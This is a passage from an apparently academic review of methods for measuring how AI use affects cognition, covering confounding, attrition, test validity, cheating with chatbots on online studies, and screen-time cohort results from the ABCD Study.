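Within-person models compare each person with herself over time, which removes the constant effects of every stable trait, including traits researchers haven't measured. For example, a student's parents have the same education every term, so comparing her scores from terms when she used AI more and terms when she used it less removes any constant effect of their education. The models assume that nothing else affecting her scores changes at the same time as her AI use.

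Simple versions also assume that past scores don't influence AI use. If a student who normally scores 100 has an unlucky term, scores 94 and turns to AI, her score will probably return to 100 anyway, and the model will count the six-point gain as an effect of AI. If the 94 was the start of a longer decline, the model will count the rest of the decline as harm from AI.

Small studies suggest that influence could realistically run in both directions. Li, Yang and Bao (2026), in *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, questioned 260 Chinese design students on 14 teaching days. When students used AI more than usual, they felt slightly more confident in their design work on the next teaching day, and when they felt more confident than usual, they used AI slightly more on the next teaching day. Students with more daily hassles also used AI more and were less confident on average,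 so stress is another confounder.

Within-person results also need many waves of data. *Student engagement and self-regulated learning across standard and AI-enhanced flipped learning* first found that some kinds of engagement predicted how students later managed their own learning. A model that separated stable differences between students from changes within each student did not reproduce this, but with only three waves, the model was too unreliable to be conclusive.

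*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is the largest study to use pupils' own earlier scores. It used up to 30 months of exam results for 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county to compare changes in the scores of pupils who started using AI with changes among pupils who never did. Within six months of starting, pupils' scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% (1.4 standard deviations) lower than they would otherwise have been. Losses on entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size, which was 18% for college and 24% for high school. If these estimates are right, short experiments badly understate the harm.

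The losses are surprisingly large, although Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across subjects compresses the spread of scores, and that the losses would be about half as big on a more usual scale. Because the comparison is difference-in-differences, a lasting difference in motivation can't explain them, but a change in motivation could. A pupil who loses interest in school may stop revising and start using AI for homework in the same month, and her scores would then fall even if using AI had no effect on them.

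Sibling comparisons remove a different set of confounders, because siblings share parents, a home and about half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers have used family controls of this kind to study screen time. The comparison assumes that siblings differ in AI use for reasons unrelated to their ability, which may not hold if the weaker student uses the family's AI subscription more. It also assumes that one sibling's use doesn't affect the other, which may not hold if one uses AI to do the other's homework.

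Sibling comparisons are harder to interpret because AI assistants change over time. A girl who turns 15 three years after her sister will have different assistants at that age, so comparing the sisters at 15 mixes the effect of AI use with the effects of everything else that changed in those three years. Comparing twins avoids this problem, but there are fewer twins than other siblings.

Errors in measuring AI use also bias sibling comparisons more than comparisons of unrelated people, because siblings' true use is similar while their reporting errors may not be. In the previous section's example, random errors shrank the estimated effect to 16% of its true size. If siblings' true use correlates at 0.5 and their errors are independent, a sibling comparison would shrink it to about 9% of its true size. Within-person comparisons have the same problem when people's use changes little from year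 to year.

### When almost everyone uses AI

All of these methods need people who could plausibly have made either choice. This condition is called positivity. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* defines it as each level of exposure having a probability above zero for every combination of past exposure and characteristics that occurs in the population.

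Weighting fails when a group has too few non-users, and AI use is approaching that point. Around 80% of the pupils in the Chinese study had started using it by June 2025. Suppose only 5% of strong writers and 1% of weak writers avoid AI. In a cohort with 5,000 weak writers, the 50 non-users would have to represent all 5,000, so each would count as 100 people. A few with unusual reasons for avoiding AI, such as a strict religious upbringing, could determine the result.

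Weights also multiply over time. If a student has a one-in-ten chance of avoiding AI each year and avoids it for three years, that student would count as 1,000 people before stabilisation. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* describes two remedies, trimming and truncation. Trimming removes people whose probability of using AI is close to 0 or 1, but the result applies only to those who remain. Truncation caps the largest weights, which leaves some of the confounding in place.

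Waiting for the remaining non-users to start won't help much in studies of adults. About seven in ten of the non-users Gottfried and colleagues surveyed said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year, and only 5% thought it highly likely.

People who would use AI if they could are a better comparison group than people who choose not to use it. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employer restrictions were one of the main barriers to using ChatGPT at work. Researchers could compare people who do the same job at firms that allow AI and firms that forbid it, provided the firms don't differ in other ways that affect skill.

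Researchers can also compare amounts or kinds of use. Strömberg and colleagues used homework times to distinguish kinds of use. About 81% of AI users finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks on it, as if the AI had done the work, and the exam losses were concentrated among them. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. The two kinds of user had similar earlier achievement, but those who rushed may have cared less about learning, which Contractor and Reyes expect to lead to delegation. Comparing kinds of use keeps the comparison group large, but it doesn't remove the confounding.

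### People who leave and people who never join

Selective attrition can make AI appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose AI doesn't change scores, and users and non-users both start as an even mix of strong writers, who average 110, and weak writers, who average 90. If half of the weak users drop out, perhaps because they dread a test without AI, the remaining users average 103.3 while the non-users still average 100, so AI appears to raise scores by more than three points.

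Researchers can weight for dropout as they do for AI use. Half of the weak users stayed, so each one who stayed counts twice, and the average returns to 100. *Study protocol for a target trial emulation*, a plan for comparing two kinds of dialysis, calculates weights for both treatment and dropout every six months and combines them. Weighting for dropout works only if the recorded information explains who leaves. If a student drops out because her writing has become much worse since the last test, researchers have no score that shows the decline.

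The results depend heavily on the weights when few people return for follow-up, as in the emulated trial of AI use and depression by Perlis and colleagues. The Chinese data have a less obvious gap. Strömberg and colleagues surveyed pupils in June 2025 and then looked up their past results, so they missed pupils who had already left school. If AI contributed to some of those departures, the study would understate the harm.

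Volunteer bias arises before the study begins. Suppose AI use and ability are unrelated in the population, and 20% of AI users take part because the subject interests them. Among non-users, 20% of strong writers take part but only 5% of weak writers, who have no interest in AI and dislike tests. The non-users in the study might then average 106 and the users 100, so AI would appear to lower scores by six points.

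Humlum and Vestergaard show how to check whether people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. They invited 100,000 workers and got about 18,000 complete responses. With register data on everyone, they could check that respondents were similar to the population in age, earnings and wealth. They also randomly varied the reward for taking part. People who respond only to a larger reward are more reluctant, so their answers give some idea of what the people who refused are like. The main findings held up under these checks. A cohort study could run both checks with school records and randomly varied payments.

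### How far unmeasured motives can be dealt with

Sceptics say the most important confounder will always be missing, because an annual questionnaire can't capture why students delegate one assignment and not another. That decision depends on how tired they are, how much they like the subject and what they think the essay is for. The experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this view, because a pretest of three easy problems explained little of the gap between people who used the assistant and people who ignored it. But a cohort study could measure ability far better than that pretest did.

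Epidemiologists reply that they don't have to remove every bias if they can detect it and limit its size. One way to detect it is with a negative control, an outcome that the same confounders would affect but AI use couldn't, such as reading scores from 2021. If students who became heavy users after 2023 already had lower reading scores in 2021, even after weighting for everything else on record, then some confounding remains. This assumes that the confounders affected scores in 2021 much as they do now. AI use in the year after a test is a less reliable check. It can't affect the earlier score, but a bad score may lead a student to use more AI, so a link between the two wouldn't prove that a confounder was missing.

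Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. In the simplest case, the false effect equals the difference in how common the confounder is among heavy and light users, multiplied by its effect on scores. The table shows the false loss in scores, in standard deviations, that would appear if the confounder were indifference to learning.

| Indifference is more common among heavy users by | It lowers scores by 0.25 | It lowers scores by 0.5 | It lowers scores by 1 |
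|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 20 percentage points | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 40 percentage points | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The plain chatbot in the trial by Bastani and colleagues lowered exam scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. If a cohort study found a loss of that size, an unmeasured motive of ordinary strength could explain all of it. The Chinese study's loss of 1.4 standard deviations is much harder to explain this way. Even if every pupil who took up AI lost interest in school in the same month, no other pupil did, and this lowered their scores by a full standard deviation, 0.4 standard deviations would remain unexplained.

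Epidemiologists studying smoking had the advantage of a very large effect. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered the suggestion that some hidden trait caused both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so to explain this the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could find such a trait. The same argument could establish a very large harm from AI, but not a modest one.

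For modest effects, researchers have to combine methods that are likely to have different errors, which epidemiologists call triangulation. Unmeasured motives could bias a weighted cohort analysis, reporting errors would shrink a sibling comparison's estimate, and a staggered rollout of AI licences could mislead if the first schools to get AI were already improving. If all three find a similar loss, it is less likely to be an error, because the different problems would have to produce about the same wrong answer by coincidence. Agreement is less convincing if the methods share a flaw, such as a test that no longer measures writing in the same way.

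Researchers can also test their adjustments against a trial. Wang and colleagues describe checking an emulation against a high-quality trial, then extending the same design to people the trial didn't cover. In an AI cohort, researchers could offer a random subgroup a year's subscription and estimate the effect of the extra use. They could then estimate the effect of the same amount of use among everyone else, using only weights to adjust for the recorded confounders. If the two estimates differ, the recorded confounders are not enough. If they agree, researchers have more reason to trust the weights over ten years, although motives that hardly matter in one year may matter more by the tenth.

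## Whether a change in cognition can be measured

A cohort study and a trial can reach the same wrong conclusion about the effect of AI if they use the same poor test. Researchers also have to decide what counts as harm. Suppose a woman writes worse without AI at 30 than she did at 25, but better with it. She may have lost a valuable skill or exchanged it for a more useful one.

### Scores with and without AI

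One argument for testing people with AI is that most of them will work with it. An employer who always provides an assistant cares about the finished report. A test without AI also leaves out whatever people have learned to do with it. Ru points out that an AI user may retrieve less information herself but compare more sources, or write less of the first draft but do more evaluating and integrating. After ten years of this, she could be an excellent editor who drafts badly, and a closed-book essay would measure only her drafting.

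Supporters of unassisted tests reply that a score with AI measures the person and the model together, so it can rise just because the model got better. The case for unassisted tests is stronger for children, who Brookings warns may never build the skills they leave to AI. A ten-year-old also doesn't know which job she will want or what tools she will have in 2040, so skills she can use without AI give her more choices.

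Part of this dispute is about how much unassisted skill people need to use AI well. Researchers could test this by planting errors in an assistant's report and checking whether people with better unassisted scores catch more of them. If they do, a loss of unassisted skill will eventually lower assisted performance too. If they don't, there is less reason to worry about adults who always have AI at hand.

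Ru suggests regular tasks without AI, tests with a fixed model, or tests with controlled help, while people keep access to AI the rest of the time. A study could give people similar tasks under all three conditions, as in this invented example.

| | 2027 | 2032 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 56 | −4 |
| The same fixed model in both years | 70 | 73 | +3 |
| The person's usual tools | 70 | 85 | +15 |

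This person has become worse at working alone and slightly better at working with a given model. The remaining 12 points of her gain come from newer tools, or from her skill in choosing and using them. Researchers with only the first row would report harm, and those with only the last row would report a large benefit.

Companies retire old models, so researchers would need a fixed model that they can store and run themselves. But by 2032 that model will seem clumsy to people used to newer assistants, which could lower their scores. Researchers could introduce a second fixed model halfway through the study and use both for a year to link the results.

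### A test for each outcome

| Outcome | Suitable test without AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Specific skill | The task itself, such as writing an argument from a set of documents | Results may not apply to other skills |
| Memory | Recalling a text or word list at once and again days later | People at home can take notes |
| Reasoning | Unfamiliar number series and visual puzzles | People learn the type of puzzle |
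| Critical thinking | Judging arguments and evidence, partly in writing | Graders may change their standards |
| Judgement of one's own ability | Predicting a score, then taking the test | Needs a sound test to compare with |

Brookings suggests that the NIH Toolbox, a set of tests with norms for ages seven to 85 and over, might help to track children's thinking. It also asks whether such tests would detect the effect of putting less effort into thinking. They may not, because basic abilities such as working memory are hard to change. A study that used only general tests could therefore miss a large decline in essay-writing skill. Its main outcome should be a skill that people delegate to AI.

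Researchers can measure how well people judge their own ability by subtracting their actual score from the score they predicted. A student who expects 80 and gets 60 overestimates herself by 20 points. Cash and colleagues also ask whether people will mistake an AI's output for their own thinking. Researchers could test this by showing participants passages from their work a month later, asking whether they or the AI wrote each one, and checking the answers against chat logs.

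### Self-rated critical thinking

In the review by Žnidarič and colleagues, papers on AI focused on higher-order abilities such as critical thinking and creativity, while research on older technologies mostly covered attention, memory and executive functioning. Critical thinking is harder to test than attention, so researchers often ask people to rate their own critical thinking.

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), a widely cited survey of 666 people in Britain, found that heavier AI users had lower critical thinking scores. Its 23 questions covered participants' backgrounds, AI use, offloading and critical thinking. Gerlich describes the critical thinking measure as "self-reported and assessed" and drew some items from the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment. But most of the questions used a six-point scale from "never" or "strongly disagree" to "always" or "strongly agree", and it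 is much easier to agree that you check your sources than to find a flaw in one. The full Halpern test has 25 multiple-choice and 25 written items about realistic situations.

Self-ratings can change when ability doesn't. People may rate themselves lower after comparing their reasoning with a chatbot's every day, or higher after their assisted work wins praise. According to a critique summarised by the University of Maine at Presque Isle, many of Gerlich's items for different concepts are also nearly redundant. People's answers about whether they let AI make decisions and whether they think decisions through themselves will be related even if AI has no effect on anyone's ability.

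Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a duplicated table and states that the conclusions are unaffected, but the updated paper still reports the same education result, *F* = 1401.81, for both critical thinking scores and "deep thinking activities", which it treats as a separate variable. Two different measures would almost never match so exactly, so one of the tables probably contains the wrong numbers.

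People can also be wrong about what helps them learn. Ru describes an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues with 405 students aged 14 and 15. Students who took notes on a text, with or without a language model, understood and remembered it better three days later than those who used only the model. But students preferred the model to note-taking and thought it more helpful.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues found in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025) that knowledge workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. These self-reports are useful evidence about how people believe they work, but weak evidence about their ability, since someone who thinks less about a routine email may still be able to think hard about a contract.

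### Repeating a test for ten years

Practice effects can hide a decline. If heavy AI users lose two points of ability between two tests, light users lose nothing, and everyone gains two points from having taken the test before, the heavy users' scores will stay the same and the light users' scores will rise by two points.

| | First test | Second test | New recruits tested at the second date |
|---|---|---|---|
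| Light users | 50 | 52 | 50 |
| Heavy users | 50 | 50 | 48 |

The original heavy users score 50 on both tests, so a study that followed only them would find no harm. The heavy users among the new recruits, who have had no practice, score 48. The practice effect is therefore 50 − 48 = 2 points, and subtracting it from the original group's second score shows a 2-point loss. This works only if the new recruits resemble the original members in age, earlier ability and AI use.

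A study can measure a cognitive loss from heavy AI use by comparing heavy with light users, provided that both groups gain equally from practice on the tests. If heavy use lowered scores by two points, but practice raised light users' scores by three points and heavy users' by only two, the gap between the groups would be three points, and the study would overstate the loss by one point.

*Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025) compared about 30 people, some with AI assistance and some without, on parts of a standard intelligence test before and after the intervention. Both groups improved on arithmetic and on spotting what was missing from a picture, and the improvements did not differ significantly between them. Without the control group, researchers could have attributed the improvements to AI. Vocabulary scores fell in both groups, so researchers can't correct for practice by subtracting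 the same amount from every test score. They can reduce practice effects by giving people a trial run before the first real test and by rotating test versions of equal difficulty.

A test can also measure different things in different generations. An analogy that mentions a telephone directory tests reasoning in a 60-year-old, but in a 15-year-old it partly tests general knowledge. If this lowers the share of correct answers by 20 percentage points on each of five questions, the average score falls by one point even though nobody reasons any worse.

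Researchers check for this by testing measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability get the same expected score whichever group they belong to. A common model for the score on question *i* is

*X*(*i*) = *τ*(*i*) + *λ*(*i*) × ability + error.

Here *λ* is how strongly the score depends on ability, and *τ* is the expected score when ability is zero on the model's scale. Researchers can compare group averages only if both numbers are the same in every group. If *τ* is lower for people born later, the question has become harder for them for some reason other than ability.

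*Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to people who took tests at home with and without webcam supervision. The reasoning, processing speed and creative thinking tests passed. The memory test failed, and the researchers had to let six of its 27 *τ* values differ between groups. A long-term study could run the same check on birth cohorts, then base its comparisons on the questions that still work the same way across them.

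The check can miss a change that affects all questions in proportion to *λ*, because this looks exactly like a change in ability. Moving a test from paper to a screen might have such an effect, so researchers should randomly assign people to the old or new format in the year the format changes. They can also keep essays from earlier years and have graders mark old and new ones together without seeing the dates.

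Ceiling effects hide losses among able people. If a test has a maximum of 30, a student who would first score 34 on a longer test, and later only 31, scores 30 both times. The pretest of three easy problems used by Liu and colleagues may have had this weakness. Floor effects hide losses among the lowest scorers, since a child who starts at zero can't fall. Adaptive tests, which give harder questions after correct answers, reduce both problems. To follow children from age 10 to 20, researchers also need some questions in common between neighbouring ages to put all the scores on one scale.

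A low score may also mean that someone didn't try. In Scherrer and colleagues' study, people tested unsupervised scored slightly lower on reasoning and processing speed. They may have concentrated less, but the differences could also be due to chance. Effort matters especially in studies of AI use because Liu and colleagues found that people who had just used AI skipped more problems.

Researchers can help separate effort from ability by paying a random half of participants for correct answers. If heavy users score five points below light users without payment but only one point below with it, most of the gap is probably due to effort. Researchers should still report the difference in effort, because a habit of giving up early can harm someone's work even if her ability is intact. Recording skipped questions and very fast answers helps measure effort.

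### AI use during the test

An unassisted test doesn't measure unassisted ability if participants secretly use an assistant. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their 712,930 submissions on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants. About 68% of these users had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but only 1% of all submissions were assisted. 5% of the users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

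The rate is higher in some studies. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) examined keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants and concluded that about 9% had used AI or some other outside help. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin tested only about 50 people in each condition and couldn't confirm AI use with certainty.

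Cheating by even 9% of participants could seriously distort a study of AI use. Asher and colleagues found that suspected cheaters scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than other participants. If 9% of heavy AI users cheated and gained that much, while no light users cheated, the heavy users' average would rise by 0.09 × 1.5 = 0.135 standard deviations. That would hide about two-thirds of a true loss of 0.2 standard deviations.

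Heavy users probably cheat more. In the Prolific records, the odds that a submission was assisted roughly doubled with each standard-deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use. About half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or cognitive performance, so the problem extends beyond opinion surveys.

Cheating may also increase as people get used to a study. Scherrer and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2020), who studied 510 US students and found that both the number of cheaters and the benefit they got from cheating grew over a semester. If cheating grew this way in a ten-year study, the rising scores would look like learning.

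Louis Hickman, a psychologist quoted in Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025), thinks that few if any unsupervised tests will stay safe from language models. But people don't always cheat when they can. Dabdoub and Pool, in *Testing After ChatGPT*, found almost no change in job applicants' average scores on two cognitive tests after ChatGPT's release, even though applicants had a strong reason to cheat. A small group could still have cheated without changing the average much.

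Supervising tests helps, though the effect is hard to measure. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) describes a comparison of 648 students in which scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower with webcam supervision than in earlier unsupervised courses. Stress and other differences between the courses could explain part of the gap. The ALEKS response times are more specific evidence, because the faster answers to word problems appeared only in unsupervised tests.

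A webcam alone isn't enough to detect cheating. Scherrer and colleagues saw three of 74 supervised participants cheat, for example by photographing the screen, but they didn't record the screens, so they could have missed a chatbot in another window. Keystroke records can reveal pasted text, but not an answer that someone reads on a phone and types. Prolific's AI detector covers only open-ended questions, while about 53% of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers.

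Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and may work on some platforms. Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI use among 50 Prolific participants who got this request, although the rate was already low without it. Blocking copy and paste was less successful on Mechanical Turk, where it lowered data quality.

AI agents that complete a whole study are a different danger. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for them among 5,200 respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies probably came from a chatbot, compared with about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study.

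Response times may not reliably reveal an AI agent. In *CogArena* (2026), agents could finish online experiments without reproducing typical patterns of human behaviour. But *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* argues that unusual response times don't prove that a participant is a bot. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the researchers whose claim it disputed accepted that their markers were insufficient, but showed that bots could perform three typical tasks.

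Researchers running a cohort study know who their participants are, so the main risk is that participants get help on the tests. The most important tests should take place in person, at school or at a test centre. If testing everyone in person is too expensive, researchers can supervise a random subgroup of heavy and light users at each wave and use the results to estimate how much cheating inflates the other scores. They should not rely on volunteers for this subgroup, because people who refuse supervision may differ in ability.

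### Temporary and lasting losses

Suppose heavy users score six points below comparable light users on their first day without AI. The gap may disappear within a week as they get used to working alone. It may shrink over several months as they practise a skill they had stopped using. Or it may remain until somebody teaches them something they never learned. A single test on the first day can't distinguish these cases.

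Researchers could run a randomised withdrawal trial with a break of one to three months. They should test different people on the first day, after a month and after six months, since repeated tests would give people practice. They also need to record how much unaided work people do during the break, because someone who spends it on holiday has no chance to regain a skill.

Giving a short refresher course to a random half of the participants who stopped using the assistant would provide further evidence of whether they had lost the skill. If former heavy users catch up after two hours of teaching, and beginners need 20 hours to reach the same level, the former users had kept most of it.

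Some losses may appear only while people still use AI, which could explain why the Polish endoscopists seemed to get worse and the Norwegians didn't. A study of working adults should therefore test them without AI both during an ordinary working week and at the end of a break. If scores are low only during the ordinary week, people have probably become less attentive without losing the skill.

Existing research tests people after much shorter delays than a long-term study would. Ru cites an eight-week study of writing in which students who handed over more of their reasoning to AI did worse without it at the end. The study assigned whole classes to its conditions, with only six classes in total, and one condition combined limits on AI with compulsory reflection, so it can't establish what caused the difference.

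How long a study should last depends on how quickly a loss could appear:

- Pupils need about ten years of follow-up from age ten, with supervised tests every year or two. This covers secondary school and the first years of work or university, when they have to use what they learned.
- Working adults need about five years, with tests every six months for the first two. A skill may decay within months, but researchers need longer to see whether the loss levels off and whether refresher training keeps working.
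- Older people need at least ten years, with tests about every two years to limit practice effects.

The last group must be followed for so long because small differences in ageing take years to become visible. If AI use sped up cognitive decline by 0.02 standard deviations a year, heavy users would be only 0.04 behind after two years but 0.2 behind after ten. Many participants will become ill or die in that time, and those who decline fastest are the most likely to miss the next test. Researchers should offer home visits and ask participants in advance for permission to use their medical records, so that they can still learn about people who become too ill to take a test.

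## What screen-time cohorts found and how far they can be trusted

Researchers have studied children's screen use for decades, and a long-term study of AI use will face many of the same difficulties. Children chose how much to use phones and social media, the technology changed between survey waves, and the heaviest users often differed from other children before they started. AI researchers have made little use of this experience. Žnidarič and colleagues mapped citations between papers and found that the AI literature was almost entirely disconnected from research on smartphones, multitasking and social media.

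The ABCD Study, which recruited 11,875 children at age nine or ten between 2016 and 2018, has some of the best data on screen use.

### How the ABCD Study measured screen use

Children estimated how long they spent on six activities outside schoolwork: television shows and films, online videos, video games, texting, video chat and social media. They gave separate answers for a typical weekday and a typical weekend day. Nagata, Al-Shoaibi and colleagues (2024), in *Screen time and mental health*, combined the answers into a daily average:

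(5 × weekday hours + 2 × weekend hours) ÷ 7.

A child who reports three hours on weekdays and six at weekends averages about 3.9 hours a day. At the first visit, the children averaged 4.0 hours, nearly all of it television, videos and games. Social media took up 0.1 hours.

The survey questions changed as the children grew up. In *Longitudinal changes in screen time, sleep, and sports/exercise activity in early adolescence*, Nagata, Helmer and colleagues (2025) had to leave out internet browsing, which the survey didn't cover in the first two waves, and online videos, which it didn't cover in the fourth. Even without these, average screen time rose by 3.3 hours a day over three years. Children gave some of the later answers during the pandemic, when schools were closed, so the rise partly reflects the pandemic as well as the children's age.

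### Social media and words remembered

Nagata, Wong and colleagues (2026) report the most direct result on cognition in *Associations of adolescent social media use trajectories with spatial and verbal memory*. They analysed 7,528 of the children, using reports of social media use from the first visit and from one and two years later (Year 1 and Year 2). A statistical model grouped children whose use followed similar curves, and the researchers chose a version with three groups. About 55% of children used almost no social media, reaching only 0.1 hours a day by age 13. Another 39% reached 0.8 hours, and the remaining 6% (417 children) reached 3.1 hours.

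In the memory test, a child hears 15 unrelated words and repeats as many as she can. She does this five times, so the highest possible total is 75. She then hears a second list as a distraction and tries to recall the first list, immediately and again after 30 minutes. In a separate test of mental rotation, she sees a figure in different positions and has to work out which hand is holding a briefcase.

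The table compares the two groups of users with the group that used almost no social media. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, race and ethnicity, household income, parents' education, study site, symptoms of depression and attention problems, other screen use, and the child's first score on the same test. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Test at Year 2 | Low but increasing use | High and increasing use | Standard deviation of scores |
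|---|---|---|---|
| Words recalled over five trials (out of 75) | −1.38 (−1.82 to −0.94) | −1.90 (−2.76 to −1.04) | 9.1 |
| Words recalled after the distraction (out of 15) | −0.38 (−0.52 to −0.25) | −0.61 (−0.89 to −0.32) | 2.7 |
| Words recalled after 30 minutes (out of 15) | −0.41 (−0.55 to −0.26) | −0.55 (−0.84 to −0.27) | 2.9 |
| Share of rotation answers correct | −0.01 (−0.01 to 0.003) | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.01) | 0.2 |

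The heaviest users recalled 1.9 fewer words over the five trials, or about 0.4 fewer each time they heard the list. After half an hour, they recalled about half a word fewer on average. They also got about one more question wrong on the 32-question rotation test.

Nagata and colleagues call these differences small, but they look larger in standard deviations. The memory gaps for the heaviest users are about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a typical child from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. The exam loss from the plain chatbot in the trial by Bastani and colleagues was similar.

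### Why social media may not have caused the gap

The researchers describe their results as prospective, but they collected the last report of social media use in the same wave as the final memory test. If a girl sleeps badly at 11, falls behind at school and then starts spending her evenings on social media, the model will put her in a group with increasing use by Year 2. Her low memory score will then strengthen the link between social media and poor memory, even though her problems began before her use increased. Researchers could check for this by classifying children on their first two reports only, or by using memory scores from a later wave.

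The differences in recall also aren't proportional to the differences in use. By age 13 the middle group used social media for about 0.7 hours a day more than the lowest group, and recalled 1.38 fewer words over the five trials. The highest group used it for another 2.3 hours a day but recalled only 0.52 fewer words than the middle group. If social media use caused these gaps, the first 40 minutes or so a day had far more effect than the next two hours. A simpler explanation may be that families who let an 11-year-old use any social media differ from families who don't. The highest group is small, though, so its true gap could be considerably larger.

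The adjustment for family background was coarse. It divided parents' education into two categories, "high school or less" and "college or more", and about 85% of children were in the second. A child whose mother left college after a year counted the same as one whose mother had a doctorate.

Finer categories would still not account for genetic differences between children. *Genetic influence on family socioeconomic status and children's intelligence* (Trzaskowski, Harlaar and colleagues, 2014) analysed DNA from 3,000 unrelated children and found that genes partly explain why children from better-off families score higher on intelligence tests. Income and education only imperfectly measure what parents pass on, so a study that adjusts for both may still compare children with different genetic advantages.

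Children with weaker general ability, learning and memory at nine or ten also went on to spend more time on social media and video games. *Prospective Predictors of Adolescent Screen Time and Problematic Screen Use* (Grund and Luciana, 2025) found this in more than 4,700 ABCD children followed for four years, even after adjusting for income and parents' education. The links were weak, with coefficients between −0.05 and −0.10 standard deviations.

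Adjusting for the first memory score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one test measures memory imperfectly. Suppose future heavy users truly remember five fewer words on average at the start, and 70% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real differences in memory. The adjustment will then remove 3.5 of the five words and leave 1.5, which is most of the gap that Nagata and colleagues found. The other adjustments might remove some of the rest.

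Scores on the five trials also fell slightly, from an average of 44.8 to 44.2, although the children were two years older and had taken the test before. A harder list or less effort at the second visit could explain this. If heavy users made less effort than the other children, some of the gap between the two groups would be due to motivation.

Errors in reported use probably do the opposite, since random error usually makes an effect look smaller. In a substudy of 67 children that Grund and Luciana cite, self-reports correlated at only 0.49 with phone records. The memory study therefore can't show that social media does harm, and it doesn't set a reliable upper limit on any harm.

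### Different results from the same cohort

Sauce, Liebherr and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of digital media on children’s intelligence*, also used ABCD data but separated watching, gaming and socialising (social media, texting and video chat). Their outcome was a single intelligence score based on five tests, including the word list and the rotation test. They adjusted for income, parents' education and neighbourhood, and for a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants on cognitive performance.

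At nine or ten, children who watched more videos scored lower on intelligence, with a coefficient of −0.12 standard deviations. The coefficient was −0.10 for socialising and close to zero for gaming. Over the next two years, however, children who had gamed more gained more intelligence (+0.17), and so did those who had watched more videos (+0.12). Socialising had no detectable effect. Researchers with only the first wave could easily have concluded that watching videos harms intelligence.

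Sauce and colleagues translate the gaming result into 2.55 IQ points for each standard deviation of gaming time. They appear to have multiplied 0.17 by 15, the standard deviation of IQ scores. But 0.17 is a fraction of the standard deviation of children's *changes* over two years, which is probably smaller than 15. If that standard deviation were five points, the gain would be less than one point.

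The result for watching is fragile. It was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers adjusted for parents' education alone instead of the broader measure of family background. It also disappeared when they separated television from online videos. The gaming result held when they adjusted for parents' education alone.

The genetic adjustment improves on most screen research but is incomplete. Intelligence is highly heritable, but polygenic scores of this kind explain only 7 to 10% of the differences in cognitive performance, so most of the genetic influence remains unmeasured. The scores are also less accurate for children without European ancestry.

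An additional analysis of 1,102 siblings found no significant effect of any kind of screen use on the change in intelligence. Sauce and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the small sample. But the analysis separated differences within families from differences between families only for genetics, not for screen use. It therefore doesn't directly compare a child who games a lot with a sibling who games less, and it can't rule out a family influence on both gaming and intelligence.

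The two ABCD studies conflict less than they seem to. Sauce and colleagues measured socialising at the first visit, when about 83% of the children in Grund and Luciana's sample didn't use social media, so there was hardly any use from which to detect an effect. Nagata and colleagues measured use as it grew, which gave them more variation but weaker evidence about whether use or the outcome came first.

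Results from cohorts in other countries also conflict. Sauce and colleagues cite a Brazilian study of 3,800 people in which television, games and computers had positive effects on later working memory and intelligence, and a New Zealand study of about 1,000 in which more childhood television predicted attention problems in adolescence. Recent reviews tend to find harm, especially for the youngest children. *Digital media exposure and pediatric health*, the Italian Society of Pediatrics' 2026 recommendations, cites a large Canadian study of 18-month-olds in which each extra half hour a day on mobile devices more than doubled the odds of parent-reported speech delay. Parents may also hand a phone more often to a toddler who is already slow to talk.

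The association between screen time and attention problems can shrink considerably when researchers account for earlier differences. In *Association of screen time with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder symptoms and their development*, Shou, Yamashita and Mizuno (2025) found a coefficient of 0.109 between screen time and symptoms at the start of ABCD. The coefficient for symptoms two years later, adjusted for the earlier symptoms, was 0.032.

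Brain scan results are inconclusive. Shou and colleagues found that children with more screen time later had a slightly thinner cortex in three regions, but these differences did not explain the change in symptoms. *Screen Time Is Associated with Altered Neural Maturation* (Atalay, Newman and Druzgal, 2026) reported differences in a newer measure of brain tissue but none in grey matter density. Without a test of what the children can do, it's hard to know whether such differences matter.

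None of these studies compares the same child's cognition during periods of heavier and lighter screen use. ABCD now has enough waves for some such comparisons, at least for tests repeated several times.

### Hundreds of millions of possible analyses

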